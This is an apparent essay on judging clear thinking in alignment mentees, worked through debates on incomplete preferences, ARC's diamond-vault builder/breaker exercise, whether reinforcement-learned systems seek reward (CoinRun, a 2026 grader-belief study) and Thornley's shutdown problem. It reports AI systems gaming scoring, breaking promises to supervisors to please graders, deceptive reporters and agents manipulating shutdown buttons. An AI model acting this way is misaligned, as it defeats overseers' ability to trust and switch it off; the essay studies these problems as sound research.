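They can do better by giving up some vetoes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy 40 times, and have anchovy and be offered pepperoni another 80 times. If both drop their vetoes completely, David gains 2 on each of the 40 occasions and loses 1 on each of the 80, so he breaks even and has little reason to agree. If John still drops his veto completely but David drops his with probability one half, about 40 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and about 40 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, so the net effect is to replace 40 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, and John and David each gain 40.

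Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit to more complete ones. They present the argument as a sketch and note that, oddly, John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Thornley's reply relies on this oddity. An agent that foresees both swaps can accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't foresee them may miss out on pepperoni, but it won't know this, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

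Wentworth answers that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley then treats the unknown trade as a gamble. Suppose swapping A for B brings a 50% chance of a later swap to A-plus. The agent compares keeping A with taking the gamble, and if it prefers neither, it may choose either.

Another participant objects that keeping A is dominated, because the gamble is sometimes better and never worse. If the later offer comes, the agent could have had A-plus, which is better than A. If it doesn't come, the agent could have had B, which is no worse than A.

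This sounds compelling, but Thornley shows that the principle behind it leads to a circle. With a fair coin, it has these consequences:

1. B is better than a toss between B-minus and A-plus, because B is better than B-minus and no worse than A-plus.
2. That toss is better than A, because A-plus is better than A and B-minus is no worse.
3. A is better than a toss between A-minus and B-plus, for the same reason as in the first step.
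4. That toss is better than B, which completes the circle.

This is an unusually good counterexample because anyone can check the steps in a minute, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The circle depends on both the principle and the gaps, so someone who is sure of the principle could reject the gaps instead. The participants also mean different things by "dominated". The objector compares the outcomes for each way the coin could land, while Thornley asks whether the agent prefers one gamble to the other.

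Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formally proves that an agent following a refined version of the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Petersen also considers the worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences will fill them one by one as it makes choices, until it acts like a utility maximiser. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it ever preferred the hay. Some gaps can be filled when the agent meets options it had never considered, and Petersen proves a limit on how much this can happen.

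The original claim, that an agent must maximise expected utility or be exploitable, therefore looks false for agents that can plan ahead. Wentworth and Lorell's argument works better as a claim about designers, or a training process, choosing preferences for an agent that won't plan ahead. Even then, it needs assumptions about which trades are likely. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face a situation where choosing A forfeits A-plus and one where choosing B forfeits B-plus. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated outcome is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so filling the preference gap between A and B doesn't help. We don't yet know whether real training would push systems to fill their gaps, which matters for Thornley's own proposal to use gaps to keep agents willing to be shut down.

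### What to ask of a counterexample

A mentor can use this dispute to work out what a good counterexample has to do. First, it has to meet the claim's conditions. A toddler who keeps swapping toys in a circle doesn't count against a claim about capable agents. Neither does an agent that loses money when it didn't know what trades were coming, since its ignorance explains the loss.

A counterexample also has to show an agent that doesn't maximise utility. A mentee might offer the two pots of ten dollars, because the agent has no preference between them. But a utility function can give both pots the same number, so the agent may still be a maximiser. The egg and album example works because no utility function can give the album the same number as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar while giving the egg plus a dollar a higher number than the egg.

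Finally, the mentor should make the obvious repair to the claim and check whether the counterexample still works. Wentworth once suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This agent won't swap A for B, so it never ends up with A-minus. But if the second trade offers A-plus instead, the agent misses out because it never left A. That small change defeats the counterexample, whereas an agent that looks ahead copes with both versions. Shah's twitching robot also fails this test, since restricting utility to outcomes deals with it. It is still valuable, because it forces people to state and defend the restriction.

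A mentee can give a good example without understanding why it works. They might think that nobody can rank the egg against the album because both are priceless. The mentor can check by asking for a near-miss pair, two cases that differ in one important respect and get opposite verdicts. Two identical Fabergé eggs are just as priceless, but adding a dollar to one would make it the better choice, so pricelessness isn't what prevents people from ranking the egg against the album.

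The mentor should also try cases that the mentee hasn't met, since anyone who has read Thornley can describe the egg. A couple who will only move to a flat that both of them prefer is a new example, but it has the same structure as the pizza one. A case with a different structure is harder for the mentee. For example, the mentor could ask what happens to an agent that can't remember what it has turned down.

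Thornley's rule refers to past options, so this forgetful agent can't follow it. After swapping A for B, it has no reason to refuse A-minus. A mentee who works this out is close to the central point of a more technical disagreement. In his 2022 book of money-pump arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues for completeness by assuming that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Thornley replies that an advanced AI system could take its past into account, but the forgetful agent can't do this.

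### Do people who can give examples understand more?

The evidence comes mainly from students learning definitions. In 1997, Randall Dahlberg and David Housman gave eleven third- and fourth-year mathematics undergraduates a few minutes to study the definition of a "fine function", which is a function with a root at every integer. They interviewed the students and inferred that those who had studied by generating examples reached a better initial understanding.

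*Research Sampler*, a summary by Annie and John Selden, describes what went wrong for the others. Students who memorised the definition or took it apart phrase by phrase often misread it. Some thought the function only had to be zero at the integers where it was defined. A function that is defined only at the positive integers and is zero at each of them meets this condition but isn't fine. Students who reformulated the definition could tell whether a given function was fine, but they had trouble finding counterexamples to false conjectures. So a mentee who correctly sorts a mentor's examples may still be unable to produce their own.

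Eleven students is a very small sample, and they chose their own ways of studying. Generating examples may have helped them understand, or those who understood quickly may have found it easier to generate examples. Not knowing which is a serious problem for a teacher deciding whether to assign the task, but less so for a mentor, because if examples reliably go with understanding, they are a useful sign of it whichever causes the other.

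In *Does generating examples aid proof production?* (2011), Iannone, Inglis and colleagues tested the teaching claim more directly. Undergraduates studied a new concept either by generating examples or by reading worked solutions to the same tasks, then tried to write proofs. Those who generated examples did no better. In a second, interview-based study, students overwhelmingly found their examples by trial and error. Iannone and colleagues suggest that how much students learn may depend on how they generate examples, and conclude that researchers don't yet understand the method well enough to recommend it.

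Results with concepts from psychology are also mixed. In one experiment, learners who generated examples were better at applying the concepts to disruptive classroom behaviour, but no better at recalling the definitions or classifying new examples. When Hamilton used the same basic procedure in 1999, he found no advantage on any measure.

These experiments tested whether producing examples helps people learn, so they don't show that examples are a bad sign of understanding. But the finding about trial and error does affect how a mentor should interpret them. A student who tries ten functions and keeps the one that works has shown that they can check a case against a definition, though perhaps not that they know why it works. A mentor can find out by asking how the mentee arrived at the example and what they would change to make it fail.

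Mentees are unlikely to do this checking reliably on their own. Amanda Zamary, Katherine Rawson and John Dunlosky reported in 2016 that students do not accurately evaluate examples they have generated, and that feedback does not help. Those students were learning concepts with accepted definitions, which should make judging examples easier than it is for agency.

Putting numbers in an example helps because other people can check them. In the career example, Thornley considers a gamble with a 10% chance of A-plus and a 90% chance of B, and gives its expected money score as 0.11. It should be 1.1, since A-plus scores 11 for money and B scores 0. With the correct figure, the gamble scores 4.26 and 5.84 under the two weightings, while A scores 6 and 4, so the agent still has no preference between the gamble and A, and the example still works.

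## Anticipating objections: does a trained system want reward?

The third sign is that a mentee raises the objections to their own claim before the mentor does, even though it is usually easier to find a counterexample to someone else's claim. Alignment researchers have an exercise for practising this, in which one person, the builder, makes a proposal and another, the breaker, tells a plausible story of how it fails. The builder then repairs the proposal or drops it. A mentee working alone has to play both parts.

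### Builder and breaker

The best-known version comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after various sequences of actions, then picks a sequence whose video looks good to people. It might pick one that swaps the diamond for a fake. The researchers therefore want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the system that truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

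A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. For example, train it on situations so simple that people are sure of the right answers, and hope it stays honest in harder ones.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which says how the AI system and the people each model the world.
3. The builder says what the reporter should learn in that case, which is to translate the system's own picture of the vault into human terms.
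4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. This one works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, perhaps by asking for details until it contradicts itself.

Both reporters give the same answers in training, so the training can't favour the honest one. They differ only when the system fools the camera in a way no person would notice. The builder might then suggest that a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. This person knows what they did, so they can label the results. The breaker answers that a reporter could reason as well as anyone can with human concepts. Such a reporter would catch every trick a human operator could think of but still miss one that relies on physics people don't know.

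Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to base an objection on a clearly wrong answer to a question that the model understands and has the information to answer correctly. A borderline dispute over what counts as tampering wouldn't qualify.

### Plausible and probable failures

ARC says it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". The story can be unlikely, as long as it is consistent with itself and with what people know about the world. The test is this strict because a method that works on today's systems might fail suddenly on more capable ones, leaving no time to find another. ARC admits that the test could make it miss methods that rely on how real models happen to be structured.

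Some stories fail to meet even this low bar. Paul Christiano once imagined an AI system that predicts everything by simulating physics in fine detail. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself in the same detail. He then found a less extreme version that raised the same difficulty, so the objection still held.

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) applies the exercise to conceptual work. Demski warns that people easily mistake a breaker's story for a prediction. Someone who reads a lot about alignment might conclude that researchers expect trained systems to seize control of their own reward, when often the writers meant only that a reward signal can't rule this out. Demski also allows a version of the game in which the builder claims only that something will probably work. In that version, the breaker's story matters to the extent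 that it is likely.

A mentee has to match the objection to the claim. A story with a 1% chance of coming true refutes "this can never happen" but hardly weakens "this probably won't happen".

### Playing it through on reward

Suppose a mentee claims that a system trained by reinforcement learning wants reward, because training keeps whatever brings in more of it.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a system trained with reward doesn't necessarily want reward, because "selected for X" doesn't in general imply "wants X". Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Training selects for behaviour that brings reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal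 is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who want other things.

Turner also gives an account of what reward does. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do that, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself. But doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying, so if it cares about tidying, it has a reason not to.

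The mentee can still claim that training favours behaviour that brought reward, and that wanting reward is one of several motives that could produce that behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, extends this point to other forecasts. Some people expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward for its own sake, others expect a bundle of habits that depend on the situation, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A system with any of these motives could behave in ways that training rewards.

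### The coin at the end of the level

So far the objection rests on argument and an analogy with evolution. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had already tested something close to it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

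This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a simple rule that only ever moves or jumps to the right. The simple rule succeeds that often because the coin is often in the way.

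If the trained agent went after the coin in some levels, always got it there, and otherwise did exactly as well as the simple rule, it would have gone after the coin in about 8% of levels (3.63 divided by 44.5). The true share may be lower, since the agent had learned to avoid monsters and the rule had not. Armstrong and colleagues work for a company and were promoting its remedy, but this comparison doesn't depend on the remedy. They also watched the agent jump against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

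A defender of the original claim could reply that perhaps the agent does want reward and expects to find it at the end of the level, where it always was. The agent would then be running right because it is mistaken about where the reward is.

Another result from Langosco and colleagues weakens this reply. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent heading for where the critic expected reward should have stopped at the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached it, it went straight through and kept going right. The mismatch isn't shocking, since the critic only guides training and doesn't choose moves, but it does mean that the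 one part of the system that explicitly predicts reward wasn't steering the agent.

An agent may come to pursue something that accompanied reward in training, and what it pursues depends partly on how varied the training was. The mentee might now make the opposite claim, that reinforcement learning gives agents the wrong goal, but that is also too strong. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere.

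### Which systems does the argument cover?

The next objection is that Turner's argument doesn't cover every kind of reinforcement learning. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern told Turner reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The AI system in ARC's vault shows why this could be right. It searches for actions it predicts people will rate highly, so the predicted rating directly determines what it does.

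Turner discusses one such case, an algorithm called value iteration. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible state, and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. Eventually a large reward anywhere in the world affects what the agent does in its current state. Turner replies that this is guaranteed only under conditions that real systems don't meet, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy a robot. In September 2023 he added a note that narrows the claim further, to agents trained with model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly without planning ahead. CoinRun's training method is one of these.

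Language models raise a more serious problem for Turner's argument. He anticipated the question of why an agent wouldn't think "putting rubbish away will lead to reward" early on and have that thought strengthened. He answered by asking why, if the room is blue, the agent wouldn't think "putting rubbish away will lead to the wall being blue". This is a good answer for a robot that starts out knowing nothing about reward. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read a great deal about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, and much less about blue walls.

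Turner wrote in the original essay that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. He later withdrew his argument as it applied to this case and said he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that it won't arise by itself. To prove him wrong, researchers would have to publish an example of a model that, across varied tasks, chooses more reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone instructing the model to maximise reward. The model would also have to interfere with the reward signal, for example by deceiving whoever assigns it.

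The last condition matters because in 2025 and 2026 researchers often found language models exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. A model that passes a test without doing the intended task may want a high score, or it may have learned only that such shortcuts work, and its behaviour looks the same either way.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents that made different claims about what its grader rewards, then put the copies in the same situation. In one test, the model had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave its task unfinished. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. A model with a fixed habit of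 cutting corners shouldn't change like this. In another test, when the researchers trained an open model to exploit its scoring, the average shift in its behaviour towards what the grader supposedly rewarded rose from 33% to 86%.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents the same study and compares the problem with CoinRun, where the agent also did the right thing in training for the wrong reason. But the evidence here points in the opposite direction, because these models adjusted to what they believed would bring reward, while the CoinRun agent followed something else.

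This is strong evidence against the claim that trained systems never act for the sake of reward. It doesn't meet Turner's conditions, because breaking a promise isn't interfering with the signal. It also doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, since a model might please its grader to protect some other goal. The mentee can now defend the claim that some language models act on beliefs about what their grader rewards, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. This is narrower than "a trained system wants reward", but it gives a listener a much better idea of what to expect.

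### Four levels of the skill

A mentee could contribute to this argument at four levels, which differ in what they show about understanding.

| Level | What a mentee might say | What the mentor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a known objection | "Evolution selected for passing on genes, and that isn't what people want." | Which step of your argument does this break? |
| Finding a new objection | "Maybe the agent wants reward and thinks it's at the wall." | What would we see if that were true? |
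| Finding the objection that would change one's mind | "If a model kept giving up its task to raise its score, I'd drop my view." | How often, and on what kinds of task? |
| Revising the claim | "My argument only works if the system has no idea of reward when training starts." | What have you given up, and what still stands? |

A mentor often can't tell whether a mentee thought of an objection or read it somewhere, because the mentor doesn't know everything the mentee has read. It helps to ask what the objection predicts. Langosco and colleagues' own explanation was that their agent was just going right. They thought of a rival explanation, that it was heading for the wall, and tested it by making the wall passable. A mentee who has only borrowed an objection will find it harder to design a test like that.

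People can also list good objections that wouldn't change their minds. A mentee may raise five problems they can already answer and never raise the one they can't. Turner's 70% figure is somewhat arbitrary, but he chose it in advance, so others can hold him to it.

Revising a claim is different from giving in. CoinRun refutes the claim that every system trained by reinforcement learning wants reward, but the claim that some do could still be true. A mentee who concludes from CoinRun that no trained system wants reward has gone further than the evidence supports. One who changes their mind whenever the mentor looks doubtful may be reacting to the mentor. The mentor can check for this by occasionally raising a bad objection and seeing whether the mentee defends the claim.

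### Why people rarely object to themselves

Studies of everyday reasoning suggest that people don't easily anticipate objections. In an experiment David Perkins published in 1985, people with educations ranging from high school to graduate school reasoned aloud about public questions. They gave far fewer reasons against their own position than for it, and extra years of education made little difference. Perkins and his colleagues later found that people could give many more opposing reasons when asked for them directly.

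Part of the difficulty in anticipating objections is that people don't look for them. A mentor who asks "What's the best objection to that?" learns whether the mentee can find one, but not whether they would have looked for one without being asked. Researchers have to do this unprompted, so the mentor should sometimes wait before asking.

Deanna Kuhn's 1991 book *The Skills of Argument* reports interviews with 160 people, from teenagers to people in their sixties, about the causes of problems such as prisoners returning to crime. She asked each person what someone who disagreed might say, and many could not produce an argument against their own theory. Parole officers, who knew a lot about prisoners, did not reason noticeably better about them than other people, while a handful of philosophers did very well.

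This suggests that a mentee can know reinforcement learning thoroughly and still be poor at criticising their own ideas about it. The philosophers may have learned the skill from their training, or people who already had it may have chosen philosophy. Neither Perkins nor Kuhn tested whether people who raise objections to their own ideas go on to understand a subject better. Their results show that such objections are uncommon, which makes them more informative when a mentee raises one, but a mentor still has to assume that mentees who raise them understand the subject better.

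Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford have studied a more demanding task, which they call the Ideological Turing Test. People write arguments for a position they reject, and those who hold the position judge the result. This prevents people from passing by arguing for a weak version of the position. A mentor could ask a mentee who agrees with Turner to write a paragraph defending the view that reward is the target, and show it to someone who holds that view. If that person says "that isn't what I think", the mentee has been answering the wrong objection. Passing the test shows that the mentee understands an existing view, but not that they could find an objection nobody has made yet.

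### Stock objections and early ideas

Rewarding objections might also teach people to recite them. The problem with the bad reporter in ARC's vault example is common, because nearly any training method that relies on human feedback could produce a system that models the feedback instead of learning what people meant. A mentee can therefore raise this objection to almost every proposal without thinking about any of them. Some research contests encourage this habit by giving marks for stating limitations.

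Demski says that a breaker should look for objections that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. That is good advice for research, but the broadest objections are also the easiest to reuse, so they reveal the least about the person raising them. A mentor learns more from where exactly the mentee thinks a particular proposal fails. For example, "It could please the grader here because the operator and the observer share the same blind spot" addresses a specific plan, whereas "It could learn to please the grader" applies to almost any proposal.

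One newcomer who learned this way entered ARC's contest on the vault problem and later wrote that most of the report's value had come from seeing builder and breaker in action. They never found the focus on the worst case convincing and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk. In early 2022 people in Berkeley discussed the problem over meals and held weekend retreats about it. The newcomer thought this had helped them but had some sympathy for the worry that it left people thinking less independently. This is only one person's impression, but it shows that someone can learn the method without accepting the worst-case standard behind it.

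Turner made a sharper complaint in reply to Demski's essay. He thought the exercise encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". They may abandon a promising idea because of a failure that an experiment could have shown to be unlikely. Demski answered that the builder can argue back or run the experiment. He suspected that the fault lay in treating counterexamples as final and never returning to the ideas they had ruled out. Turner agreed that he was criticising the exercise as he remembered practising it. They still disagreed about how much experiments on current networks reveal about far more capable ones.

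Both have a point, and the danger is probably greatest for beginners, because their ideas are the least developed and they are the most likely to treat a mentor's objection as final. Christiano and colleagues begin with a loose idea and let the breaker attack the whole family of proposals it could lead to. If the breaker struggles, the builder adds detail. A mentor can start more gently by asking what would have to be true for the idea to work, and only then asking whether it is true.

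It also helps if the mentee writes down which assumption led them to abandon each idea. Turner's early reply about the blue wall assumed an agent that starts out knowing nothing about reward. Someone who had noted this assumption would know which part of the argument to reconsider for a system that starts out as a language model.

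## Separating subquestions: can an agent be indifferent to shutdown?

Suppose a mentor asks how to build an AI system that people can always switch off. A natural first answer is "make it indifferent to shutdown", which could mean that the agent obeys the off switch, that it uses no resources to change the chance that someone will use the switch, or that it ignores this chance when it makes plans. The fourth sign of clearer thinking is that a mentee separates questions like these.

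The answer matters because an agent can usually pursue its goals better while it is on. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program, with a more powerful agent. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down, so its goals can't lead it to resist. A powerful agent might know about its off switch and be able to disable it, in which case whether it shuts down depends partly on its goals.

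Thornley defines the *shutdown problem* as the problem of designing an agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Each part rules out an agent that the others allow. A robot that works hard and never touches the button, but keeps working when someone presses it, fails only on obedience. A robot that works hard and shuts down when someone presses the button, but hides the button behind a cupboard, fails only on leaving the button alone. A robot that stands still all day and shuts down when someone presses the button fails only on competence.

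### A contest for newcomers

In late 2022, AI Alignment Awards announced two research contests, one on the shutdown problem and one on goal misgeneralization. The organisers said the contests were mainly for people who had never done alignment research, partly to find those who might be good at it. Entrants sent in 500 words, and the organisers planned to ask the promising ones for more. The contests are therefore a rare chance to see what experienced researchers praise in conceptual work by people they don't supervise.

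A reader of the announcement quoted the official rules, under which understanding a core problem counted for 25% of the judging, explaining how the proposal addresses that problem for 50%, and explaining the proposal's limitations for 25%. The organisers replied that they had accidentally posted an old version of the rules and had now replaced it, so the judges may have used different weights. The announcement itself included a similar request that anyone proposing a solution explain how it met the known difficulties and how it might fail.

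Even the 50% in the quoted rules was for explaining how a proposal helps. An entrant could in principle have scored well with a proposal the judges didn't expect to work, as long as the explanation was good.

AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries. In July 2023 it announced seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, with an abstract and a judge's comment for each. The largest went to Elliott Thornley for his entry on the shutdown problem. Thornley was not a typical newcomer, since he is the philosopher who wrote the argument about gaps in preferences described earlier.

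Nate Soares judged Thornley's entry and praised it for "decomposing the shutdown problem into finer-grained assumptions" and arguing coherently about which of them researchers could feasibly weaken. He also wanted it to be much more concise and to examine more closely what happens when an agent violates the standard axioms of expected utility. Soares co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced the problem, so he was well placed to see what the entry added, though perhaps inclined to like work that built on his own.

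### Three links in an argument

Thornley's entry contained two theorems, and the published paper has three. The three theorems each cover a different step in the explanation of why a useful agent would often interfere with its shutdown button.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button if it does nothing. By interfering, it could lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will reliably lower the chance, and an agent that prefers what happens after a press will reliably raise it. One condition is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a larger chance of X and a smaller chance of Y.

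This leaves open whether the agent has any preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent usually will. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short or a long run before it shuts down, and might discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when it compares two runs of the same length.

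If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, and four in a short run to three in a long one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. With six short runs and six long ones, at most six of the 36 possible pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. This calculation assumes that its preferences are complete, transitive and unaffected by which other options are available.

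A mentee might reply that interfering with the button takes time and energy, which the agent would rather spend on its job. The remaining theorem shows that a patient agent may interfere anyway. A reasonably patient agent should prefer discovering no facts now and 101 at the next step to discovering 50 now and none at the next step. If it is also indifferent to an extra step with no discoveries, it would give up the 50 facts now to avoid being shut down before it can discover the 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice.

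If Thornley is right, a designer who wants an agent to leave the shutdown button alone has to build one that violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley therefore asks, for each condition, whether anyone could train a useful agent that violates it and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable. The table gives his 2024 answers for most of the conditions.

| Condition | An agent that breaks it | Thornley's assessment |
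|---|---|---|
| Thinks at least one step ahead | Acts without predicting what follows | Hard to see how it could be useful |
| Prefers better chances of better outcomes | May choose a smaller chance of what it wants | Fails at minimally sensible action |
| Has transitive preferences | Can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A | Perhaps trainable, but no clear help with shutdown |
| Doesn't mind having tried to manipulate the button | Dislikes manipulating the button | Natural idea, but no way yet to check that the dislike is general or strong enough |
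| Ranks two options the same way whatever else is available | Changes its ranking when the menu changes | Some promise, but known versions fail in several ways |
| Has complete preferences | Has gaps between some options | Still under investigation |
| Is patient | Cares little about later steps | Promising, but costs usefulness |

He found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. Still, a mentee who had written this would have given a mentor good evidence of clearer thinking, because it replaces "make it indifferent" with a list of specific changes and gives a separate reason to doubt each one.

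Training an agent to dislike manipulation shows why the two questions need separate answers. If a trainer punishes an agent whenever it blocks a person's way to the shutdown button, the agent will probably stop doing so. But it may have learned only not to block the way, and may later talk the person out of pressing the button or build a decoy. Training against one kind of manipulation is feasible, but it doesn't tell us whether the agent can be trusted around the button.

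### What became of the split

Thornley argued in his contest entry that completeness was the most promising condition to break, and his later work pursues this. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent with "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A *trajectory* is roughly a possible life of the agent, up to shutdown. A POST agent that likes paperclips prefers a life with ten paperclips to an equally long one with five, but it has no preference between a short life with five paperclips and a long one with a million.

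A POST agent has a preferential gap between lives of different lengths, like the one between the egg and the album, so it isn't indifferent between them. Thornley admits that a person's gap closes when one option gets bad enough, whereas the agent's never does, however much either life improves or worsens. People use "not caring" to mean both indifference and preferential gaps, but only the gaps help with shutdown.

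His 2025 paper also defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Trainers can therefore aim for an agent that chooses at random between lives of different lengths. They can give it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices so that it can't just alternate. Thornley and his coauthors report that this works well in simple reinforcement learning agents, and a follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extends the work to language models.

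But an agent that chooses at random between a short life and a long one might resist shutdown half the time, and Thornley needs further conditions to rule this out. With these added, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. If resisting shutdown would leave it with even one fewer paperclip at every length of life, it won't resist, because it sees no benefit to offset the loss.

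The fact-finding agent would give up a lot to stay on, so the loss from interfering with its shutdown button couldn't deter it. Even a tiny loss is enough to deter the POST agent, because nothing outweighs it. The argument seems to require that resistance involve some loss, though, since an agent that could disable its button without losing anything would have no reason to leave it alone.

Other researchers have also found the split useful, at least as a position to argue with. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines each of Thornley's assumptions and asks whether his argument supports a conclusion about catastrophe. This is a fair question, because an agent that reliably tries to prevent shutdown may fail, or may succeed and do little harm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps his three-part statement of the problem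 but models shutdown as a yes-or-no component of every action. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which is about testing how agents behave around shutdown, cites three of his papers.

So the split has held up well as a way of organising research. It is much less certain that it will lead to a solution, since the successful training experiments used simple agents and Thornley helped to run them. Soares could see in 2023 that the assumptions were distinct and worth examining, but he couldn't have known whether dropping completeness would work. Three years later, nobody knows whether it would work for powerful agents.

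### Two reasonable conditions that form a circle

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a result that uses only two conditions on an agent's preferences.

- The *betting condition* applies when two actions bring the same chance of shutdown. The agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility.
- The *indifference condition* applies when one action has higher expected utility than another if the agent shuts down, and also if it doesn't. The agent should prefer that action, whatever it does to the chance of shutdown.

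Snyder calls the two conditions "sane pure bets" and "weak indifference", and proves that an agent can't satisfy both in every situation unless its preferences are circular. Each condition sounds harmless, because an agent that breaks the first wastes opportunities and one that breaks the second gives up utility to change its chance of shutting down.

A table with invented numbers shows how this happens. Utility here measures how much useful work the agent gets done.

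| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if it shuts down | Utility if it stays on | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 9 | −1 | 8 |

The expected utility of action 4, for example, is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.

By the indifference condition, the agent prefers action 1 to action 2, because action 1's utilities of 1 and 11 are higher than action 2's utilities of 0 and 10. For the same reason, it prefers action 3 to action 4. Actions 2 and 3 have the same chance of shutdown, so by the betting condition the agent prefers action 2, which has an expected utility of 9, to action 3, which has an expected utility of 1. Actions 4 and 1 also have the same chance of shutdown, so it prefers action 4, with an expected utility of 8, to action 1, with an expected utility of 2. The agent therefore prefers action 1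 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser avoids the circle by violating the indifference condition. It prefers action 2 to action 1, although action 2 leaves it one unit worse off whether or not it shuts down, because action 2 cuts its chance of shutdown from 90% to 10%. It also prefers action 4 to action 3, and so gives up one unit to raise that chance from 10% to 90%. The agent tries to avoid shutdown in one choice and seeks it in the other, but it has no attitude to shutdown as such. In both choices, it wants to be in the situation where its action yields more utility.

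Soares thought the result would be useful for examining proposals, because one can ask which of the two conditions a proposal gives up and how its supporters justify this. Thornley's later agent, for example, gives up the betting condition. It ignores the probability of each length of life, so suppose it gives equal weight to shutting down and staying on. The four actions then score 6, 5, 5 and 4. The agent prefers action 1 to action 2 and action 3 to action 4, as the indifference condition requires, but it also prefers action 1 to action 4, which breaks the betting condition.

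The agent prefers action 2 to action 3 only if it gives shutdown a weight below 0.5, and action 4 to action 1 only if the weight is above 0.6, so no fixed weight produces both preferences.

This makes the agent less useful. With equal weights it picks action 1, which gets 2 units of work done on average, even though action 4 would get 8 with the same chance of shutdown. How much this matters depends on how often the time of shutdown affects the best way to do a job. For example, an agent planning a long project that its owner will probably cancel on Friday might waste most of the week.

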